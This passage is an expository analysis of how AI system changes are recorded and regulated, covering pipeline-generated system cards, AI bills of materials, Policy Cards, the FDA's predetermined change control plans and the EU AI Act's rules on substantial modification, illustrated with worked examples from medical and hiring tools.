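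Open-weight models do not fit the proposal well. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it, change its precision and offer the result through an API, and the original developer cannot report changes it doesn't know about. Abraham and Bucknall leave this problem to future work, but the obligation to report changes could fall on whoever runs the service. Together AI already discloses the precision of the models it hosts, including many that other companies trained.

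## Records generated with each software release

A rule that providers must report every edited prompt and adjusted filter would be tedious to follow by hand. The strongest case for schemas is that software can generate these records with each release. Many records go out of date because writing them is a separate job that people put off. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) quotes an engineer whose startup usually gives documentation a low priority, and who then spends a lot of time explaining the system to people anyway.

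Most software already passes through a release pipeline, a chain of programs that assembles, tests and installs each new version. The pipeline needs a list of the model, filters and settings to install. If it also copies that list into the record, every change that goes through the pipeline updates the record.

### A card written by the pipeline

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, describes how to generate a system card with each software release. The process starts with a JSON Schema, a machine-readable file that specifies which fields a record must have and what each may contain.

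During a release, the pipeline fills in the card from existing sources. It takes the model version and test results from the company's list of models, the hosting set-up and filter thresholds from configuration files, and known hazards and their status from the issue tracker. A validator then checks the card against the schema. The pipeline signs the card, gives it the same version number as the release, and produces a human-readable copy. Because successive cards have the same structure, a program can list every difference between them. The company can also block a release if, for example, the card has no security contact or shows an older filter version than the previous card.

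Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health chatbot whose card is at version 1.2. Users find that they can get dangerously wrong medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. After complaints rise, staff investigate and give the hazard an identifier, ASH-2025-0142. Engineers then make the filter more sensitive and add a line to the system prompt. The company publishes card 1.3, which lists the hazard and both changes.

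The card was a good record of the repair, but it did not help find the fault, which live monitoring detected while card 1.2 was still current.

According to an earlier entry in the chatbot's changelog, version 1.2 changed some model parameters to make answers faster, without affecting any safety components. A pipeline can copy the new parameters, but a person has to judge their effect. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in 2026, also to shorten waits, users complained about worse answers.

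### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, including those inside other components. If someone discovers a flaw in a common component, a company can search its lists for every product that contains it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in 13 other countries, recommends a new list for every build or release. It identifies SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. It also recommends that authors state whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld, which an empty field does not show.

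An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, divided into seven groups.

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, signature, time of last update |
| Whole system | 9 | Version, components, flow of data |
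| Models | 13 | Version, hash, training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls such as filters, certifications |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

The performance group covers security and operations, so it has no element for a chatbot's accuracy or the share of harmful requests it refuses. A list may link to a model card for such results. The working group also considered an element for a system's autonomy, which would matter for agents, but left it out. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the guidance as likely to change as AI develops.

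Companies that build on a hosted model may be unable to access its files. In that case, the record's author should enter the model's hash as unknown, which is honest but leaves the customer without the most precise identifier on the list.

SPDX added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom helped write the fields, report that the working group considered 103 and kept 36. The group made only 11 of them compulsory so that ordinary projects could comply. The fields include known biases, training settings and the energy used in training. But the group found configuration and deployment, which make up much of the system layer, hard to capture and postponed those fields to version 3.1. It had started work in 2021 and held 82 meetings by May 2024, so revising a schema can take far longer than filling one in with software.

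### Policy Cards

Model cards and bills of materials describe a system, while a Policy Card contains rules that an agent must follow as it works. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) gives each rule five parts: the actor, the action, its target, a condition, and an effect. The effect is to allow the action, deny it, or send it to a person for approval.

One example governs an agent that makes payments for a bank's customers in the UK. In shortened form, three of its rules are:

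| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, trusted device, no sanctions match, at most £2,000, and not a first payment to this person |
| Ask a person | Risk score of 0.70 or more, untrusted device, mismatched location, possible sanctions match, or a first payment of £1,000 or more |
| Deny | Identity check not passed, confirmed sanctions match, suspected money-laundering account, or signs of tampering |

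Suppose a customer wants to send £500 to someone for the first time, and every check is satisfactory. The first rule does not allow the payment, the second does not require approval and the third does not deny it, so these rules leave the payment undecided. Mavračić prints only some of the rules, so another might cover this case, and a default of asking a person would close the gap. But none of the validator checks that Mavračić lists would find the gap. They cover problems such as missing fields, invalid dates and unknown effects, so a card can pass them all and still leave some cases undecided.

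The agent can read the card itself, or a separate gateway can check each action before it takes effect. The gateway seems much safer, because a model may misread or ignore an instruction.

But a gateway can apply a rule perfectly and still allow a fraudulent payment. If fraudsters change their methods, a kind of fraudulent payment whose risk score used to be 0.80 might now score 0.60. The gateway would then allow it, because the rule depends on a score that concept drift has made less reliable.

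### Three changes to one chatbot

Suppose a clinic keeps all three kinds of record for its chatbot. The clinic might install new weights, edit the system prompt, or find that patients have started asking different questions.

| Change | Card from the pipeline | AI bill of materials | Policy Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | New card | New list with a new hash | Same card unless staff change the rules |
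| Edited system prompt | New card if the edit goes through the pipeline | Depends on what the clinic counts as an update | Same card unless staff change the rules |
| Different questions from patients | Same card | Same list | Same card, but its monitoring may raise an alarm |

Generated records work best for new weights when the clinic installs them itself. If the clinic calls a hosted model through an alias, the provider can replace the weights without triggering the clinic's pipeline. The provider may generate a new record for its own use, but the clinic's record will stay the same.

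None of the G7's 50 elements is specifically for the system prompt, and CISA lets authors omit files that are not code, though they may include configuration files relevant to security. The release records may therefore leave the prompt out. Adding a separate hash for the prompt would largely fix this, but the clinic would still have to stop staff from editing the prompt directly on the live system, because such an edit would bypass the pipeline.

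A release pipeline doesn't run when patients start asking different questions, because nobody has released anything. Mavračić's example card for a medical triage assistant could still help. It requires that cases go to a person if the assistant's confidence is below 0.8, that logs be kept for a year, and that the monitoring be reviewed every 14 days. If the new questions make the assistant less confident, the reviewers will see more cases passed to staff.

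The assistant might instead be wrong and confident, in which case the confidence threshold would have no effect. The card also sets a target for the share of escalated cases that clinicians consider justified, but that figure leaves out cases that the assistant should have escalated and did not. The clinician review that the card requires may therefore be the better safeguard.

A record can also include conditions under which it stops applying. *Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the example of a wind turbine fault diagnosis that is invalid for 48 hours after someone greases the bearing. This helps when an expert has foreseen the condition and someone reports that it has occurred.

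### What a valid signature proves

To sign a record, its author computes a hash of it and combines the hash with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash(record))

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact record and that nobody has altered it since. If a thief has copied the key, signatures made by the thief will also pass the check.

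Suppose a company signs a record that gives its screening tool a sensitivity of 0.80 when the true figure is 0.60. The signature check fails if a dishonest seller changes the figure to 0.90, but it passes if the record still says 0.80, even though that is also wrong. The signature also stays valid if the figure was correct when the company signed it and became wrong later.

CISA also says that a signature gives the recipient assurance about the source and integrity of a bill of materials, but that accuracy and completeness need other checks, such as searching the finished software for components missing from the list.

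A record's value as evidence also depends on who signs it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that trains the model and writes the record itself. Developers supply data and settings but cannot run their own code on it. The platform hashes the data and the finished model, and signs a CycloneDX list. Its signature is better evidence than the developer's would be, because the platform observed the training. Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

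Developers give up some freedom because the prototype supports only a few kinds of model. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that valid but deliberately misleading training data would pass its checks. The record ends when training ends, so it cannot link a tested model to the one customers use.

### Limited use and no measured benefit

A team at a large multinational software company tried out the SPDX fields from June to September 2024. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, the fields could supply everything in the company's ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, software could fill in 40% of the bill of materials automatically, but people would still have to find the rest.

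These percentages measure whether information has a place in the record and whether software can find it, not whether the information was correct or helped anyone make a better decision. The other projects are at an earlier stage. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have a proof of concept, and Mavračić offers worked examples. *AIGen* (2026) introduces a tool that combines pipeline data with text from a language model to write SPDX records, but leaves trials on real pipelines to future work. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe adoption of AI bills of materials as limited. None of these projects reports fewer outdated records or fewer incidents in an organisation that switched to generated records.

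Ordinary software bills of materials are better established. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include one in the technical documentation of products with digital elements. CISA claims that organisations with these lists respond significantly faster to new security flaws, though it gives no figure. The claim is plausible, because they can search the lists for the affected component. It is weaker evidence that the lists help oversee behaviour, since a chatbot can start flattering people without any component having a known flaw. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers a bill of materials insufficient without tools that use it, such as vulnerability scanners.

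### Why monitoring needs schemas too

Defenders of schemas can accept that monitoring finds many faults first, but argue that monitoring also depends on structured records. For example, if staff count 40 dangerous answers from a chatbot in June and 40 in July, the chatbot might appear stable even though separate counts for each version would show that it isn't.

| Month | Version | Dangerous answers | Requests | Rate |
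|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.2 | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| July | 1.2 | 30 | 15,000 | 0.2% |
| July | 1.3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The new version, 1.3, gives dangerous answers five times as often as the old one. Staff can see this only if every log entry includes the version and they count requests as well as incidents. They must also use the same definition of a dangerous answer in both months, or record when it changed. Otherwise version 1.3 might look worse only because they had started counting milder cases.

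In 2025, Anthropic received many complaints but had no clear way to match them with recent changes to its servers. A Policy Card addresses part of this problem by specifying which events and fields to log, how long to keep them and how to calculate each measure. For the triage assistant, the required log fields include the model version.

Comparing companies also requires shared names for hazards. In software security, the CVE system gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a similar system for AI hazards, so that two companies whose chatbots are vulnerable to the same trick can recognise it as the same problem. Until a central body exists, they would let each company assign its own identifiers, though they concede that this could produce overlaps and confusion.

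Even with a shared format, the log contains only the dangerous answers that somebody noticed. If the rate for version 1.3 fell in August, the chatbot might have improved, or users might have stopped reporting its mistakes.

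## The FDA's plan for approving changes in advance

A release pipeline records a change when a company makes it. Under US medical device law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a change in advance by describing it in a predetermined change control plan.

FDA proposed the plan in an April 2019 discussion paper to address a mismatch between AI and the ordinary rules for devices. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every month might have to apply twelve times a year. It could avoid this by keeping the model locked, but the model might then become outdated.

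Babic, Gerke and colleagues objected in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019) that the choice between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the main risks. They named concept drift, data drift (which they call covariate shift) and instability, in which a small change in the data can produce a very different answer. Both kinds of drift affect locked models too. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates", which are changes to a model's weights, can cause large and costly mistakes. If such updates are hard to recognise, a regulator who reviews them one at a time could approve several that look harmless and miss the damage they do together. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to monitor systems continuously where people use them.

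### What the law and the guidance require

Congress gave the plan a legal basis in December 2022. Under section 360e-4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has approved. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get approval for a device that falls short by promising to improve it later. The EU AI Act has a similar concept called pre-determined changes.

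The law also limits how far a change can spread to other products. Most AI devices reach the US market because FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. A manufacturer that uses a competitor's device as its predicate must use the version from before the planned changes, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. Without this rule, a version that FDA had never examined could become the standard for new devices.

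The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may propose another approach, but the FDA expects them to follow any plan it has authorised.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific, testable changes. The company must also explain how often it expects to update the device and whether every customer will get the same version.

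In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will make and test each change. It describes how it will collect new data and keep the test data away from its developers, which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining. It also sets the pass marks before it has any results. The protocol also covers how the company will deliver updates to users, what it will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

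If a new version misses a pass mark, the company should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, a damaged file spoiled the test images, but it means the company investigates its own failure.

In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This partly addresses the concern about the cumulative effect of updates, as does the FDA's recommendation that companies test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version.

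### Which changes need a new submission

A plan can cover better performance from retraining on the same kind of data. It can also cover new sources of data, such as another make of scanner, and a limited number of new inputs. Some changes in use may qualify too, for example a version tuned to a particular group within the population the device already serves. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices, including these:

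| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within an agreed margin | Claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Use on two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at certain sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
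| Feeding tube check | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Higher sensitivity and specificity | Claim of better results in a group of children |

An improvement can fall outside the plan. The ultrasound company had made its tool better for some children but had not listed that change. The new function for collapsed lungs was as accurate as the feeding tube check, but it gave the device a different use. The ventilator company had listed its change but could not follow its protocol, because it had to define the correct answers differently. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order against the company.

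Plans can cover manual updates, which a person reviews or approves, and automatic ones, which software makes by itself. The FDA treats automatic updates to the model as continuous learning. It is willing to consider them but regards them as more complex, and suggests that companies limit how far the software may change the device. It also recommends that companies discuss such updates with its staff before applying.

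A plan may also allow each hospital's device to adapt to local patients. One version name would then cover different models, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis alert. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the version each user has, including changes made for one site. Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new identifier for each new version. Keeping labels and identifiers current is manageable with yearly updates, but would be much harder if a model changed every night.

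### An update to a tool for diagnosing lung disease

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, describes how the company used the plan to introduce version 2.

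Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA trained a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath), and combined it with the first. If the forced vital capacity is missing, the software uses version 1. FDA's guidance gives age as an example of an input that a plan may add.

The new version had to pass two kinds of test. It had to meet the targets from the original study, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, by more than chance could easily explain. It also had to be no more than slightly worse than version 1, a condition statisticians call non-inferiority. For both sensitivity and specificity, the rule was

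lower confidence limit of (version 2 − version 1) > −10 percentage points

The company had fixed this margin in the protocol. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of 83 patients with IPF | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Correctly ruled out, of 217 others | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

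Both lower limits are well above −10, so version 2 passed, and IMVARIA introduced it under the plan. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Both intervals include zero, so the results do not establish that version 2 is better. Among the patients who are hardest to diagnose, those whose breathing was still close to normal, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases.

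Suppose version 2 had found 30 of the 83 patients, four fewer than version 1. It could have passed the comparison, because the margin allows a loss of that size, but it would have missed the sensitivity target. A tool with a true sensitivity of 30% would find 30 or more of the 83 about 14% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit for ruling out chance. Under the FDA's guidance, the company would record the failure and keep version 1 in use.

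Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, because differences between patients cannot explain the result. But data from these patients had also supported version 1's authorisation. Each time a company reuses a test set, its developers learn a little more about what works on those particular patients, even if they never see the individual diagnoses. The FDA's guidance includes this among the risks a company should address.

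The patients' records also came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. Suppose scanners or patients have changed since then, and both versions now find 10 percentage points fewer cases. The difference between them would still be 3.6 points, and testing them on the old scans would not reveal the decline. The FDA asks companies how they will add or substitute newer data so that results reflect current patients and care. A stricter plan could require a minimum share of recent patients in every test.

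### How many devices have a plan

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. Few have a change control plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis counted 43 devices with a plan among the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

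*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). If all 28 were among Dabek's 43, only 15 would have come from 2023 and 2025 combined. That seems low, because the FDA issued its final guidance just before 2025 began. The two teams may have selected devices differently or disagreed about what counted as a plan. In both counts, more than four in five devices had no plan.

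Dabek's team called low use of the plans a missed opportunity to improve devices, and suspected still unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may also gain little from a plan because they have no large changes in mind.

The researchers also checked the plans for the elements FDA recommends. Of the plans, 90% had a list of modifications, 83% had a modification protocol, 74% had a plan for notifying users and 72% had an impact assessment. If the team worked from FDA's public summaries, some missing elements may exist in confidential files, but a hospital cannot use a protocol it has never seen to judge whether an update will suit its patients.

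There appears to be no public count of AI devices that learn continuously, but the number is probably small. A device that makes significant changes to itself needs either a plan that allows them or a new submission each time, so at most 43 of the devices in Dabek's count could lawfully make such changes without new submissions. Many of these devices' plans may allow only manual updates, since a company can use a plan for something as simple as adding support for another scanner.

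### Changes that no manufacturer planned

A change control plan covers the changes a manufacturer intends to make to its device. When COVID-19 altered the population of patients that Epic's sepsis model was monitoring, nobody had changed the model, so there would have been no update to test under a plan. Babic and colleagues' objection still applies to cases like this.

The FDA's guidance addresses some of this. It expects manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they introduce planned changes. It suggests they explain how they will link adverse events to particular updates, how they will notice a decline in the device's performance for one group of patients, and whether they can restore an earlier version. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift. But a recommendation to monitor is weaker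 than a legal duty, and most AI devices have no change control plan that could include such monitoring.

A plan can still speed up the response once someone finds the drift. The company may already have permission to retrain the model and know which tests the new version must pass. Without a plan, it might have to prepare a new submission while doctors keep using the weaker model or switch it off.

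Products based on generative AI would be harder to fit into this system. By June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any, though in March it had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up development and review. A medical company that built its product on another company's hosted model could keep to its own protocol only if it used a fixed snapshot of the model and the host promised not to change the system layer without notice.

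From September to December 2025, the FDA took public comments on how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress then gave the agency 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to assess whether it needed new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. The Congressional Research Service described this requirement in June 2026 but did not mention a completed report.

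Opinion remains divided on whether FDA needs new powers. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA identify the changes to the law it needed. Others think the existing powers are flexible enough. FDA has become somewhat less strict in other areas, such as wellness products and software that supports clinical decisions. This may spare low-risk products unnecessary paperwork, but it may also let some of them skip the review in which FDA could ask for a monitoring plan.

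Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, nevertheless sees a shift during 2026 in the US, the EU and the UK from approval towards oversight of devices in use. He expects patients and developers to benefit only if authorities enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it. A hospital may have no staff to compare a device's answers with later diagnoses, and Harvey warns that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months.

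## The EU AI Act's rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also allows companies to plan changes in advance. Most of its detailed rules concern two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I. The other is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

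The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before these requirements took effect. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes on a copy of the Act.

### The technical file and the register

Providers must write a technical file before release, following the schema in Annex IV, and keep it up to date. They must also enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, using the fields set out in Annex VIII.

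| Content | Technical file | Register entry |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Authorities and outside assessors | The public, with exceptions such as policing |
| Identity | Version and its relation to earlier versions | Trade name and a reference that identifies the system |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Full test reports | In the attached instructions for use |
| Changes planned in advance | Detailed description | In the attached instructions for use |
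| Changes already made | Yes | No separate field |
| Monitoring plan | Yes | No |

These records are better than many model cards because they have a place for future changes as well as past ones. But neither annex requires a hash, so an inspector may still be unable to confirm that the file describes the system in use.

The 2026 amendments, published on the EU's law website EUR-Lex, shorten some records. Smaller companies may complete the technical file using a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. A provider can declare that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The provider must still register the system, but no longer has to enter its reasons or the countries where it offers the system. Authorities can request the full reasoning, but the public loses a useful baseline for judging whether the system's role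 has changed, since staff may gradually come to rely on a tool that once only prepared their work.

### Duties that continue after release

A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life, including those that could help identify a major change to it. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short to detect slow drift, since a provider that then deletes its logs cannot use them to compare this year's decisions with last year's.

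Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. It also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data a system later learns from (text of the Act reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). For example, a hiring tool can create a feedback loop if recruiters interview only the people it ranks highly and it then learns from those interviews, because they contain no data on the people it wrongly ranked low.

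The rules on post-market monitoring are broader. *Article 72*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life so that they can judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risks, and the monitoring plan forms part of the technical file.

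This duty covers locked models as well as learning ones. Its weak point is access to data, because much of the relevant information belongs to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 72 allows them to provide it but does not require them to. A separate article requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but this does not guarantee that the provider will regularly receive data on outcomes.

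### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. In short:

substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR purpose altered)

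*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, explains that the Act's concept of "substantial modification" comes from EU product safety law. Under the EU's guide to product rules, a manufacturer that modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. If authorities treat AI the same way, reassessing a modified system could be much cheaper than the first assessment.

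According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification under the Act if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical file. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives part of the law's official explanation, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change. A statement that a tool "may improve with use" would therefore probably be too vague, because nobody can assess an unspecified improvement.

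The recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so retraining by the provider's staff may not qualify for the special rule. This should make little difference if the provider planned the retraining in the first assessment, since the general definition in Article 3(23) covers only unplanned changes. The recital also includes any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system, while the article covers only changes that actually affect it. The article is the binding text, and its narrower wording excludes many harmless updates.

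For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. It therefore sets the limits of its own planned changes, whereas the FDA reviews a US device maker's plan. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for providers. A provider that sets wide limits will seldom need a new assessment, but it must still meet the Act's requirements, so an authority could act against a tool that had become biased within those limits.

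### Three versions of a hiring tool

CERRE discusses a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs at a retailer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its provider planned and assessed retraining within two limits. The tool must agree with expert recruiters on at least 85% of a set of test applications, and it must shortlist qualified women at no less than 0.90 times the rate for equally qualified men. At release the figures were 88% and 0.97.

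Every January the provider retrains the tool on the past year's applications. The next version scores 87% and 0.94, so the provider can release it without a new assessment but still has to update the technical file.

Now suppose that the tool learns every week from recruiters' decisions, and a feedback loop lowers the ratio by 2% each time. After w weeks,

ratio = 0.97 × 0.98^w

The ratio falls below 0.90 in week 4. The planned changes no longer cover what the tool has learned, and the bias probably affects compliance, so the system needs a new assessment. But a provider that measures the ratio once a quarter will not know this until week 13, when the ratio is 0.75. If the tool is retrained yearly, staff can test the new version before anyone uses it, but if it learns automatically, the live system may already have changed.

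The provider could prevent this by testing each weekly version on a copy and keeping the old one if the new one fails. Annex IV requires a description of the technical measures that keep planned changes compliant. That description is a natural place to commit to such a test, since limits give applicants little protection without a schedule for checking them.

Finally, suppose the tool stays locked but applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots. Every CV now matches the job description, and the tool's agreement with expert recruiters on new applications falls to 70%. Nobody has changed the AI system, so there is no substantial modification, however poor the rankings become. The provider must still monitor the system, which should reveal the decline, and take corrective action once it has reason to believe the system no longer complies.

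Repairing the tool could require a new assessment even though its decline did not. Retraining it in a way the provider never planned changes the system and may affect compliance. Providers can avoid a new assessment by including likely repairs in the first one, but they have to anticipate what might go wrong.

A retailer can also change who the tool affects by using it for every job it advertises. CERRE finds this case unclear. The tool's general purpose, recruitment, stays the same, but the provider assessed it only for entry-level shop work. The answer should probably depend on whether the retailer can learn anything from the original tests about how the tool will work for the new jobs.

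### Changes that the definition handles badly

A hospital may connect several AI systems, each assessed separately. In CERRE's example, one system estimates a patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses a more sensitive alarm for those with a high estimated risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, within its planned limits, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people.

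If the update moves 50 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk to the low-risk class, the second system will monitor those 50 less closely. Its alarms may come too late for some of them, even though nobody has changed it and the first system has improved. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification. The duty in Article 72 to analyse interactions is relevant, but the first system's provider may not know what the hospital has connected to it.

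Customers can change a system too. The retailer's staff might use the provider's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. These changes could alter who gets an interview without any change to the code or training data. If they amount to a substantial modification, the retailer legally becomes the provider and must arrange a new assessment.

CERRE wanted clearer rules on how the original provider should help in such cases, and the amended Act now partly supplies them. The original provider must hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. CERRE found no direct duty for the retailer to tell the original provider about the modification. The original file could therefore remain accurate for other customers while describing a system that this retailer no longer uses.

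The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE considers it unclear whether an A/B test within an existing service, such as the one OpenAI ran before its flattering update in April 2025, counts as developing the new version or deploying it. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for real-world tests, which requires a plan, registration and informed consent. A provider that avoided this route by calling every partial release a test would weaken the rule on substantial modification.

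### A threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation up to date. A company that modifies somebody else's model may become the provider of a new one, with documentation duties of its own. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. As an indicative test, they compare the computing work used in training:

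C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a company could use up to 10²⁴ more modifying it without crossing the threshold. Fine-tuning the model with 10²⁰ operations would use one ten-thousandth of that allowance. Writing a new system prompt, connecting the model to a payment tool or loosening a filter would use none of it, because these changes involve no training.

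The threshold may be a sensible way to decide who documents a model's training. A company can usually estimate how much computing it has used, and thousands of businesses that make small adjustments do not have to document a model they did not build. But the amount of computing used in training does not show how much a model's answers have changed. A system prompt that tells a model to agree with everything users write could change its answers more than a long training run on legal vocabulary.

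Other parts of the Act cover some changes to the system layer. A company can turn a general chatbot into a recruiting tool by writing a prompt template that ranks CVs. CERRE explains that the company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even though it has not retrained the model.

Gradual changes are harder to handle. Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general assistant. The personnel department first uses it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, while people still do the ranking. The assistant's purpose may change without anyone deciding to change it. An agent with access to company files might begin such work by itself as part of a larger task. CERRE points out that these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment with which to compare the new use. A better definition of "modification" would not provide that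 baseline.

### Advice on substantial modification

CERRE recommends that the Commission combine general criteria with examples. Its criteria include new functions that create new risks, and significant changes in accuracy, bias or robustness. It would also list the layers where changes occur: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. This list would explicitly address system prompts and filters, as does the component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose.

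Lists of changes that usually do or do not count as substantial modifications would help engineers most. EU guidance on medical device software already has such examples and a flowchart, and draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act has worked examples for software updates. Lists could not settle every case, because the same update may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, but they would save companies from arguing about routine updates.

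CERRE also wants ordinary updates to remain outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and such companies would benefit from this exclusion. The argument is still reasonable, since a long assessment could delay the repair of a biased tool. To guard against slow drift, CERRE suggests that a periodic review could check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would add work, but providers should already be collecting much of the evidence under Article 72.

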